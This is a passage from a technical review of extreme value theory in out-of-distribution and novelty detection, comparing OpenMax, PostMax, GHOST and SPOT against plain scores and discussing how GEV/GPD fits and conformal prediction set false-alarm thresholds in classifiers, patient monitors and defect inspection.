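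Rounding can also give different scores the same probability, even when the tail has no finite endpoint. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cumulative probability of an exponential tail rounds to 1 about 17 scale units above the threshold u. Storing the logarithm of the tail probability avoids this rounding, but it cannot separate scores beyond a finite endpoint.

### When each class has its own model

The order can change if different inputs pass through different functions. Suppose a detector measures each input's distance to the mean of its predicted class, and these distances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 in a compact class and mean 4 in a spread-out class. An unknown input assigned to the compact class lies 5 units from its mean, and a known input correctly assigned to the spread-out class lies 6 units from its mean. Raw distance ranks the known input as more unfamiliar. But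 only 0.7% of the compact class lies farther out than 5 units, while 22% of the spread-out class lies farther out than 6, so separate tail models for the two classes correctly rank the unknown input as more unfamiliar.

Whether this helps overall depends on where the unknown inputs lie. Suppose half of the known inputs come from each class, and every unknown input is 5 units from the mean of its predicted class. AUROC is then as follows:

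| Position of the unknown inputs | Raw distance | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All near the compact class | 85% | 99% |
| All near the spread-out class | 85% | 71% |
| Half near each | 85% | 85% |

Separate models make unknown inputs near the compact class easier to detect and those near the spread-out class harder to detect. In the last row, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. Dividing each distance by the average distance in its class would achieve the improvement in the first row without extreme value theory. It ranks the inputs in the same order because the two tails differ only in scale. A tail model can improve on this scaling only when the tails also differ in shape.

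Even with separate models, a GEV and a GPD in theory rank inputs in the same order if the block size m is the same for every class, because the block probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^m rises with the single-input probability p. The order can differ if m varies between classes, since p = 0.1% becomes q = 4.9% with blocks of 50 and 2.0% with blocks of 20. It can also differ if the GPD probabilities omit each class's tail share. Otherwise, only ties and errors in the fits can make the rankings differ.

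Those errors can be large. For a class of 500 images, with the top 5% in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. Suppose two classes have the same exponential tail, with an average excess of 1 over u. Both fits match that average, but the first class gets ξ = 0.2 with a scale of 0.8, and the second gets ξ = −0.2 with a scale of 1.2. An input 4 units above u in the first class then has a fitted tail probability of 3.1%, the same as an input only 3 units above u in the second. A known input 3.5 units above u in the second class would therefore rank as more unfamiliar than an unknown input 4 units above u in the first.

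Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that when data are limited, the largest distances OpenMax uses may misrepresent a class and make its Weibull model inaccurate. Noisy fits may also partly explain why SPADE did slightly worse on ImageNet. A designer could reduce the noise by estimating one ξ for all classes and fitting only the scale and level separately for each class.

OpenMax can also change the order of inputs by combining its Weibull probabilities with the logits. Neither this nor its use of separate models guarantees a better ranking, so any improvement has to be tested by experiment.

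### OpenMax on standard benchmarks

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared OpenMax with plain scores on the same trained networks. They used a small residual network for CIFAR and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged those results over three training runs. They used a larger residual network for the full ImageNet collection. They tuned the detectors on validation images, including unknown ones, that were separate from the test images. The table gives AUROC in percent. A low value for the largest logit marks an input as unfamiliar.

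| Known data and type of unknown input | Softmax | Largest logit | Nearest neighbour | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 83.3 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 |

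OpenMax did worse than softmax confidence on near unknowns in every test, including one on CIFAR-100 (76.4% against 80.3%). Its clearest success was on far unknowns with the full ImageNet collection, where it beat softmax by four points. Using the largest logit as the score, without any tail model, did slightly better than OpenMax there. OpenMax's lead over softmax may therefore come from the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax.

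Whether OpenMax beats softmax can depend on the metric. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a more recent ImageNet comparison on five sets of unknown images. OpenMax had a higher average AUROC than softmax (83.0% against 81.0%) but a worse FPR95 (68.8% against 63.8%). Most of its AUROC advantage came from iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs. On the other four datasets, OpenMax's AUROC ranged from 0.3 points below softmax's to 2.5 points above it, and its FPR95 was always worse. Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use extreme value theory, beat both methods, with an average AUROC of 87.2% and an average FPR95 of 44.4%.

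### Three tests on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) also includes the Extreme Value Machine. Its three tests each split ImageNet's classes into known and unknown ones. In the first, the known classes are dogs and the unknown ones are distant categories such as vehicles and food. In the second, the known classes are hunting dogs and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals. The third draws known and unknown classes from the same broad categories.

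van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, repeated the three tests with a different training procedure. They left out the EVM but added two newer detectors. PostMax fits a single GPD for all classes, and GHOST fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses no extreme value theory. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained only on known classes.

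| Test | Year | Softmax | Largest logit | OpenMax | EVM | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs against distant categories | 2024 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 91.6 | – | – |
| | 2026 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 | – | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Hunting dogs against other animals | 2024 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 82.0 | – | – |
| | 2026 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 83.4 | – | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Similar categories | 2024 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 81.5 | – | – |
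| | 2026 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 86.4 | – | 88.7 | 88.6 |

In 2024 the largest logit beat both Weibull detectors in all three tests. However, Bisgin and colleagues object to judging detectors by AUROC, because it doesn't measure whether known images get the right label and reflects little of how detectors perform at strict thresholds. They prefer to fix the share of unknown images that the detector accepts, then count the known images that it accepts and labels correctly. With that share at 0.1%, OpenMax accepted and correctly labeled 28% of the known images in the first test, compared with 14% for the largest logit.

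Most of this advantage disappeared with the 2026 networks, where OpenMax reached 34%, the largest logit 31%, and GHOST 45%. In the test with hunting dogs, OpenMax reached 4% and the largest logit 8%.

In the 2024 test with similar categories, ties also prevented softmax and OpenMax from accepting as few as 1% of the unknown images at any threshold, because too many of those images had a familiarity score that rounded to the maximum of 1. The EVM could get down to 1% but not to 0.1%, and the raw logits had no such limit.

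Like Vignotto and Engelke, Bisgin and colleagues blame the EVM's reliance on distances between known classes. They found that OpenMax, which uses only distances within a class, worked well on unknown inputs far from the known classes but lost this advantage when known and unknown classes were similar.

Bisgin and colleagues' tuning also raises doubts about whether OpenMax was using a tail at all. The best tail sizes on these networks were 1,000 distances per class in two tests and 750 in the third, although ImageNet classes have at most 1,300 training images. The Weibull therefore described most of the class, not just its extremes. OpenMax also worked best when they multiplied the training distances by 2 or 2.3 before fitting. They suspect that distances among training images do not match those of new images.

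### A GPD that leaves the order alone

PostMax is a good test of the argument about increasing functions. It divides the largest logit by the size of the feature vector z. In van den Bergh and colleagues' version, the result is

$$\frac{\max_c f_c}{\lVert z \rVert + 1},$$

where they added the 1 to avoid problems with very small feature vectors. PostMax then passes this number through a GPD fitted to the same quantity for correctly classified training images. The output is a probability that the input is known. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling closely related classes apart, describes the method in the same way, without the added 1. Neither description includes a high threshold, so the limit theorem for exceedances does not justify the GPD here.

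Since PostMax uses one GPD for every input, the GPD can create ties but cannot reverse the order of any two inputs. PostMax's lead over the largest logit in the two harder tests must therefore come from dividing that logit by ‖z‖. If the last layer has no bias terms, the logit of class c is ‖z‖ times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between that vector and z, so dividing by ‖z‖ leaves a score that depends mainly on the angle. *COSTARR* (2025) likewise hypothesizes that PostMax works because it uses feature magnitudes, but calls the way it uses them weak.

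The division can also worsen the ranking. It helps if unknown inputs have larger feature vectors than known ones, as PostMax's designers observed on large datasets, but *COSTARR* notes that other researchers have observed the opposite. With four CIFAR-10 classes as known data and ten CIFAR-100 classes as unknown data, van den Bergh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.7% for PostMax and 96.6% for the largest logit.

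GHOST divides the largest logit by the features' total deviation from the predicted class's mean, measured in standard deviations. It had the best AUROC in two of the three ImageNet tests and was 0.1 points behind PostMax in the other. Correcting for each class's spread can evidently work very well with an ordinary mean and standard deviation.

### Better classifiers matter more

OpenMax's AUROC in the three ImageNet tests was 5 to 8 points higher in the 2026 study than in the 2024 study. The 2026 networks also labelled more of the known images correctly, 74% to 86% compared with 68% to 78% in 2024. The two studies differ in other ways, including the final layers of the network, but older work suggests that the more accurate classifiers were an important cause of the higher AUROC.

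Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones across the standard small benchmarks. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

They then trained a small network for longer, with more varied versions of the images and softer labels. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from an earlier published figure of 67.7% to 90.1%. Using the largest logit as the score instead gave 93.6%. OpenMax had reached only 69.5% on the same kind of test, so better training raised AUROC far more than OpenMax's Weibull models did. The largest logit also beat C2AE's published results on all five benchmarks in Oza and Patel's comparison.

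MetaMax's result does not show that a tail model ranks unknown inputs better. Lyu and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.8% for it on the CIFAR-10 test, using a different network. Vaze and colleagues achieved almost the same AUROC without a Weibull model.

### What would isolate the choice of tail

None of these benchmarks changes only the tail family. The 2026 study runs OpenMax and PostMax on identical networks, but OpenMax fits a Weibull to cosine distances in each class and mixes the result with the logits, while PostMax fits one GPD to rescaled logits. The difference between their results therefore cannot be attributed to the GPD. Vignotto and Engelke's GPDC and GEVC also compute different quantities from the same features. Scheirer and colleagues held the scores fixed when they compared Weibull fits with a GEV for face matching, but they fitted a new curve for every search and did not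 test a GPD.

Such an experiment would be pointless for a single pooled score, because the two families must give the same AUROC apart from ties. An informative version would use one network and one set of distances, fit a GEV to block maxima and a GPD to exceedances separately for each class, and convert both to the probability for a single input. It would also need a control without a tail model, such as each distance divided by the class average. If all three ranked inputs equally well, the benefit would come from treating classes separately. A difference between the GEV and the GPD would mean that one of them gave more accurate fits from the few extreme distances in each class, or lost less to ties.

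## Setting the alarm level

A single tail model can help set the alarm threshold, but it cannot improve the ranking of inputs. The designer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, and the model converts it into a threshold score. The rate applies to the most extreme of m known inputs in a block-maxima model, and to each known input in a peaks-over-threshold model.

### The most extreme of m readings

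Early novelty detectors fitted a probability density to normal data and raised an alarm wherever the density fell below a level chosen by rule of thumb. Roberts (1999), in *Novelty detection using extreme value statistics*, proposed using extreme value theory to set the level, flagging points beyond the expected extremes of normal data. The applications included recordings of hand tremor and of brain activity during epileptic seizures.

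Hugueny, Clifton and Tarassenko (2010), in *A Multivariate, Multimodal Methodology for Detecting Patient Deterioration*, applied the idea to hospital patients. Conventional monitors sound an alarm when one vital sign leaves a fixed range, for example when the heart rate passes 160 beats per minute. Hugueny and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which 86% of such alarms were false. Their own method has four steps:

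1. Fit a density f to the vital signs of stable patients, using a mixture of Gaussians.
2. Find G(y), the probability that a normal reading has a density of at most y.
3. From G, calculate the distribution of the lowest density among m normal readings.
4. Slide a window over the last m readings, and raise an alarm if the lowest density in it is one that m normal readings would rarely produce, say 1% of the time.

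Using density values reduces several measurements to one number, as the limit theorem requires. It also lets a reading count as extreme when each measurement is ordinary but the combination is improbable.

If each reading consists of two independent standard normal measurements, we can calculate the alarm level exactly. At distance r from the mean, the density is e^{−r²/2}/(2π), and the probability of a reading at least that far out is e^{−r²/2}. A reading's density is therefore at most y with probability G(y) = 2πy, and the lowest density among m independent readings is at most y with probability 1 − (1 − 2πy)^m. Setting this last probability to 1% gives the alarm distances in the table.

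| Readings in the window, m | Alarm distance | Single readings beyond it | Normal windows flagged if the distance stays at 3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.72 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4.29 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.80 | 0.001% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows why the threshold has to move with m. A longer window gives normal readings more chances to produce an extreme.

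For a mixture of Gaussians, G has no simple formula. Hugueny and colleagues assume that the mixture behaves like a single Gaussian far from its centres, and then use the Weibull limit for minima,

$$P(\text{lowest density} \le y) \approx 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{y}{c_m}\right)^{\alpha_m}\right\}.$$

Here c_m is the density that one normal reading in m falls below, and α_m = m c_m g(c_m), where g is the derivative of G. An earlier version of the method simulated the extremes separately for each window length m. Trying every length from 1 to 100 with the formula takes up to 5,000 times fewer simulated readings. In simulations, the formula's shape parameter, α_m, agreed with a direct fit for m above about 15.

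The data came from 332 high-risk patients, with heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen recorded every second. Hugueny and colleagues fitted the density to 144 patients who had no crisis, kept another 144 as a control group, and tested detection on about 43 hours of labelled crisis data from the remaining 44. Short windows seemed to work best for detecting between 65% and 80% of the crisis data, and long windows for detecting as much as possible. No setting detected more than 92%, because parts of the labelled periods resembled the normal data used to fit the model.

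Readings taken one second apart depend on each other, so even with a perfect density, normal windows would raise an alarm less often than the nominal 1%.

### What m means when inputs arrive singly

In a sliding window, one extreme reading keeps the alarm on for m steps. If readings were independent and came once a second, the 1% rule would produce about 87 false alarms a day for m = 10, each lasting ten seconds, and about nine a day for m = 100, each lasting 100 seconds. The total time in alarm is nearly the same in both cases.

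A classifier that receives photographs from unrelated users has no such window. It judges one input at a time, so m is 1, and a designer who has fitted a GEV to larger blocks must first convert its probabilities to those for single inputs. A larger m is then useful only for limiting how often false alarms occur over many inputs. For example, a system that receives 10,000 known inputs a day and should have no false alarms on nine days in ten needs a false-alarm rate per input of 1 − 0.9^{1/10,000}, or about one in 95,000.

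This budget does not depend on how unusual a particular input is. In the table, a reading at distance 4 raises an alarm when m is 10 but not when m is 100. A larger m leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

### Fitting the tail instead of the bulk

The method of Hugueny and colleagues relies on the fitted density being accurate in regions with few readings. In 2013, Clifton, Hugueny, Tarassenko and colleagues therefore switched to peaks over threshold. They kept the density as the score but fitted a GPD to the lowest density values among real readings.

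This advantage comes from using real extremes, though they present it as an advantage of the GPD over the GEV. A GEV fitted to the lowest density in each block of real readings would share it. Their earlier GEV lacked it because that GEV came from the density model alone.

The density model in this study was a mixture of 400 Gaussians, based on about 3,500 hours of data from 150 stable patients. A clinical trial in Pittsburgh had already used it with a fixed alarm threshold, and Clifton and colleagues set the level u at that threshold. About 1.5% of readings simulated from the model fall beyond it. They then studied the readings beyond u in the trial's data, which included about 16,000 hours from patients without a crisis and 43 hours of crisis data.

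The simulated readings had a clearly different tail from the real readings of stable patients, which is good evidence against extrapolating from the bulk. A GPD fitted most of the real tail well but missed its far end, where a stricter alarm level would lie. The crisis readings followed yet another distribution. Clifton and colleagues suggest that this difference could separate abnormal readings from extreme but harmless ones, all of which had raised alarms under the old threshold, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many alarms their method would avoid.

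Clifton and colleagues also checked whether the readings were independent by counting records, meaning readings less probable than all earlier ones. The stable patients had produced 20 records by the time independent readings would have produced about 12. Because the GPD fitted anyway, they conclude that it is robust to dependence. This is reasonable for the probability of a single reading, although dependence still makes the estimate less certain.

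### From a tolerated rate to a threshold

With peaks over threshold, the alarm level for single inputs is the quantile s_p introduced with the fitting methods. Setting the GPD's tail probability for a single input, with k/n as the share of known scores above u, equal to the tolerated rate p and solving for the score gives

$$s_p = u + \frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{np}{k}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

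The ratio np/k is the fraction of exceedances that should raise an alarm. It must be below one, because the GPD does not describe scores below u.

For example, 200 of 10,000 known scores might exceed u = 12, by an average of 1.33. A GPD with ξ = −0.2 and σ_u = 1.6 has this average excess, and so does an exponential tail with σ_u = 1.33. The last two columns give the thresholds for these fits.

| Tolerated rate | Known scores expected above the threshold | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 |
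|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 18.3 | 22.1 |

At 1% the shape hardly matters, because the threshold lies among the observed scores. At 0.001% the thresholds from the two fits differ by almost four units. An unknown input scoring 19 would raise an alarm at every rate in the table under the first fit, but would raise one only at 1% and 0.1% under the second.

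Some detectors use the formula only where it makes little difference. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a GPD to the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 exceedances, and sets p at 1%. Half of the exceedances then lie above the alarm level, so setting the level by counting scores would give almost the same result.

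### Updating the threshold on a stream

The method by Siffer and colleagues that SPADE's fitting procedure follows is called SPOT, short for streaming peaks over threshold. It starts with a set of scores, places u at a high quantile, fits a GPD to the excesses, and computes an alarm level z for a chosen rate q. After that, as *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) explains, there are three possibilities for each new score:

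- A score below u is normal and only adds to the total count n.
- A score between u and z is a peak. It raises no alarm, but SPOT adds it to the exceedances and updates z.
- A score above z raises an alarm and does not enter the model.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 initial scores exceed u = 3.91, the tail is exponential with scale 1, and q is 0.01%. The alarm level z is 3.91 + log(20/0.1) = 9.21. If the next 1,000 scores contain no peaks, z falls to 3.91 + log(20/0.2) = 8.52. If they contain 40 peaks with the same average excess, z rises to 9.62.

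Leaving alarms out of the fit keeps anomalies from distorting it, but also removes false alarms, which are the highest known scores. In this example, false alarms make up only one exceedance in 200. With q = 1%, they would make up half, and the average excess of the remaining exceedances would be 0.31 instead of 1. The refitted alarm level would then drop, causing more false alarms and removing still more of the tail. SPOT is therefore safe only if q is far below the share of scores above u.

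SPOT also assumes that the distribution of normal scores stays the same. A second version, DSPOT, subtracts the average of recent normal scores and applies SPOT to the differences. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this as only a slight relaxation of the assumption; the variation around the average must still follow a stable distribution. Both methods can also adapt to the unknown inputs they are meant to catch. SPOT treats inputs that score between u and z as peaks, so unknown inputs in that range may raise the alarm level for later ones. If unknown inputs cause scores to rise slowly, DSPOT's moving average can rise too and hide the change.

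According to *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023), SPOT can set thresholds automatically for other anomaly detectors, and a variant that estimates the GPD from moments runs four to six times faster. Deep-learning detectors now use SPOT this way. *DeepHYDRA* (2024) applies it to the scores of transformer networks and sets the threshold from the first 10% of the training data. The detector of electric-car charging does something similar with household electricity readings, where the anomaly is a car being plugged in. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which covers floods of signalling messages in mobile networks, recalculates the alarm level at every time step.

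Some systems adjust the alarm level after calculating it, so it no longer corresponds to the chosen rate. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by a constant. With exponential scores and a chosen rate of 0.1%, a factor of 1.2 would lower the actual rate to 0.025%, and a factor of 0.8 would raise it to 0.4%. The spacecraft detector avoids sudden jumps by moving its threshold only 5% of the way towards each new estimate, so after a lasting change it needs about 14 time windows to get halfway to the right level.

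### Counting and conformal prediction

A designer can also set the threshold by counting how many scores from known inputs exceed it, as the GPDC does with its jackknife. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee on the false alarm rate. It uses n calibration scores from known inputs held back from training, and assumes that a new known input is exchangeable with them, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among them. If the threshold is the calibration score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, a new known input exceeds it with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

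With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. At α = 0.1%, it is the largest. For any lower α, the formula gives a rank of 1,000, but there are only 999 scores, so the threshold is set to infinity by convention. The false-alarm rate then stays below α because the detector never raises an alarm. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes this limit, which applies whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores.

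The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. When the threshold is the largest of 999 calibration scores, the expected false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but about one calibration set in seven gives a rate above 0.2%.

A GPD uses the data better than counting does when the tolerated rate is low. The table gives the typical error in the threshold for 10,000 exponential scores with mean 1, when the GPD is fitted to the top 200 scores and ξ has to be estimated.

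| Tolerated rate | Error with counting | Error with a GPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.001% | no finite threshold | 1.6 |

An error of 0.7 changes the false-alarm rate by a factor of two, and an error of 1.6 by a factor of five. Exponential scores fit the GPD exactly, but real scores would add some bias to the right-hand column.

Few detectors have been tested at the false-alarm rates where the GPD has its clearest advantage. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a paper on monitoring data streams for contamination, mentions that a GPD can in principle reach rates below 1/N, where N is the number of normal scores, but its experiments test only 1% and 0.1%.

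### Extending the calibration scores

Pasche and colleagues replace the missing conformal threshold with one from a GPD fitted to the calibration scores. Because the quantile formula can put the threshold too low in a finite sample, they prefer to add a safety margin:

1. Choose two small probabilities with (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α. For α = 0.01%, both can be about 0.005%.
2. Use the GPD to compute a confidence interval for the score that a known input exceeds with probability α₁. The interval should contain the true value with probability 1 − α₂.
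3. Take the upper end U of the interval as the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − α₂, U is no lower than the true quantile. In that case, a new known input stays at or below U with probability at least 1 − α₁. Multiplying the two probabilities shows that a new known input stays at or below U with overall probability at least 1 − α.

The margin can raise the threshold far above the ideal one. Suppose a designer has 1,000 exponential calibration scores, with the top 100 in the tail, tolerates a rate of 0.01%, and knows that ξ is zero. The estimated score that 0.005% of known inputs exceed is typically about 9.9, with a standard error of about 0.76 from estimating the scale alone. A normal approximation then puts U at about 13.0. Only about two known inputs in a million exceed that score, although the designer was willing to accept 100. The detector misses every unknown input that scores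 between 9.2, the ideal threshold, and 13.0. Having to estimate ξ would make the confidence interval wider still.

How the interval is computed also matters. Pasche and colleagues note that the normal approximation gives a symmetric interval, which is unrealistic for high quantiles. Resampling the scores can give an upper end that is too low. Profile likelihood, which keeps all quantiles that fit the data acceptably well, is usually the most cautious of the three but sometimes fails numerically when α is very small.

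Ordinary conformal prediction needs only exchangeable scores, and its guarantee holds for any number of them. The extreme version also needs the tail above u to be close to a GPD and the confidence interval to have its stated coverage. Theory supports that coverage only for large samples, so the guarantee no longer holds for every finite n. Some assumption about the tail is unavoidable because, as Engelke and colleagues note, regions without data contain no information. Pasche and colleagues developed the method for forecasts such as river flow, but their result also covers other scores, so a designer could apply it to an unfamiliarity score.

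### One alarm per batch

Sometimes the decision concerns a group of inputs. In *An Extreme Function Theory for Novelty Detection*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013) judge a whole time series as one object instead of judging each reading.

Block maxima are a natural choice when one alarm covers a whole batch, such as all the photographs from one production run. The designer records the highest score in each past batch of known inputs, fits a GEV to these maxima, and sets the threshold at the fitted distribution's 99th percentile. About 1% of normal batches will then raise an alarm. As with hour-long blocks of video, the designer does not need to estimate the extremal index. New batches must be about as large as the old ones, or the threshold must be adjusted for the batch size m.

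The maximum score in a batch doesn't measure how many inputs are slightly unusual. With exponential scores and batches of 100, the 99% point of the maximum is 9.21. A batch in which 20 inputs score between 3 and 9 and the rest score lower would raise no alarm, although a normal batch has only about five scores above 3, and fewer than one in a million has 20 or more. When unknown inputs produce many slightly unusual scores, counting exceedances works better than taking the maximum.

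### Images scored by their worst patch

An image can be a block. PatchCore, which detects manufacturing defects, divides each image into patches and measures the distance from each patch's features to those of the nearest patch in a memory of normal images. The image's score is the largest of these distances.

*EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) combines PatchCore with language models that accept images and can describe a defect in words. It fits a GEV to PatchCore's scores for the normal training images and sets the threshold at the fitted distribution's 98th percentile. EAGLE then gives the language model PatchCore's classification of the image as normal or abnormal, and draws red boxes around suspicious areas if the classification is abnormal. For scores between the threshold and the highest training score, where PatchCore is least reliable, EAGLE also increases the language model's attention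 to the marked image.

This is a proper use of block maxima because each image supplies one maximum and the decision is also about one image. The GEV's 2% is therefore the intended false-alarm rate without conversion. However, the patches are neither independent nor identically distributed, since neighbouring patches look alike and some parts of an object vary more than others.

A more serious problem is that the training scores are not comparable with those of new images. PatchCore's memory keeps about 10% of the training patches, and its selection method favours patches far from those already stored. Many of the most unusual training patches are therefore stored, which makes their distance to the memory zero. The rest are never far from a stored patch, which can even come from the same image. Patches from a new normal image are not in the memory and can be farther from the stored patches.

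The published results are consistent with this. Peng and colleagues report the share of defects caught and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of normal and defective images classified correctly. These two figures determine PatchCore's false-alarm rate, which should have been about 2%.

| Images | Defective images caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, average of 15 categories | 96% | 12% |
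| MVTec-AD, leather | 100% | 44% |
| MVTec-AD, carpet | 98% | 39% |
| MVTec-AD, hazelnuts | 100% | 0% |
| VisA, average of 12 categories | 80% | 4% |

Computing the scores on normal images that contributed nothing to the memory would remove the mismatch.

On MVTec-AD, EAGLE as a whole reached a balanced accuracy of 94.4% with the best of five language models, compared with 85.9% for the same model alone and 92.1% for PatchCore alone. On leather, the language model corrected all of PatchCore's false alarms. On VisA, the best result was 88.1%, practically the same as PatchCore's 88.0%.

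The GEV contributed little to these results. Peng and colleagues also tried a threshold three standard deviations above the mean training score. With one of the language models, this rule scored 93.1% on MVTec-AD and 88.3% on VisA, against 92.9% and 87.8% for the GEV. The two thresholds may have been close together. If the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, 1.2% of them exceed the three-sigma level, so it is slightly higher than the 98% point.

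Both datasets show objects under controlled conditions. On MVTec-LOCO, where many defects are logical errors, PatchCore with the three-sigma rule flagged every normal image in three of five categories. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results there to scores that do not follow an extreme value distribution. But the three-sigma rule does not use a GEV, so a bad GEV fit cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is that new normal images scored systematically higher than the training images.

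### Missed inputs and shifting data

Like ODIN's fixed threshold, these methods don't control how many unknown inputs the detector misses. PatchCore's miss rate on VisA with the three-sigma rule varies just as widely. It flagged similar shares of normal images for chewing gum (2.0%) and capsules (1.7%), but missed 5% of defective chewing gum images and 68% of defective capsule images.

The false-alarm rate is itself reliable only while known inputs keep producing the same distribution of scores. Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to a change. If exponential scores all rise by 20%, perhaps because a new camera takes noisier pictures, the false-alarm rates change as follows:

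| Intended rate | Rate after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2% | 1.6 times |
| 0.01% | 0.046% | 4.6 times |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 10 times |

Such a shift also breaks the exchangeability assumption of conformal prediction. Pasche and colleagues offer a weighted version of their method for data that change over time, and DSPOT can follow gradual drift. But when scores rise, neither method can distinguish a change in how known inputs look from an increase in the share of unknown inputs using the scores alone. Someone has to inspect and label some of the flagged inputs to find the cause.
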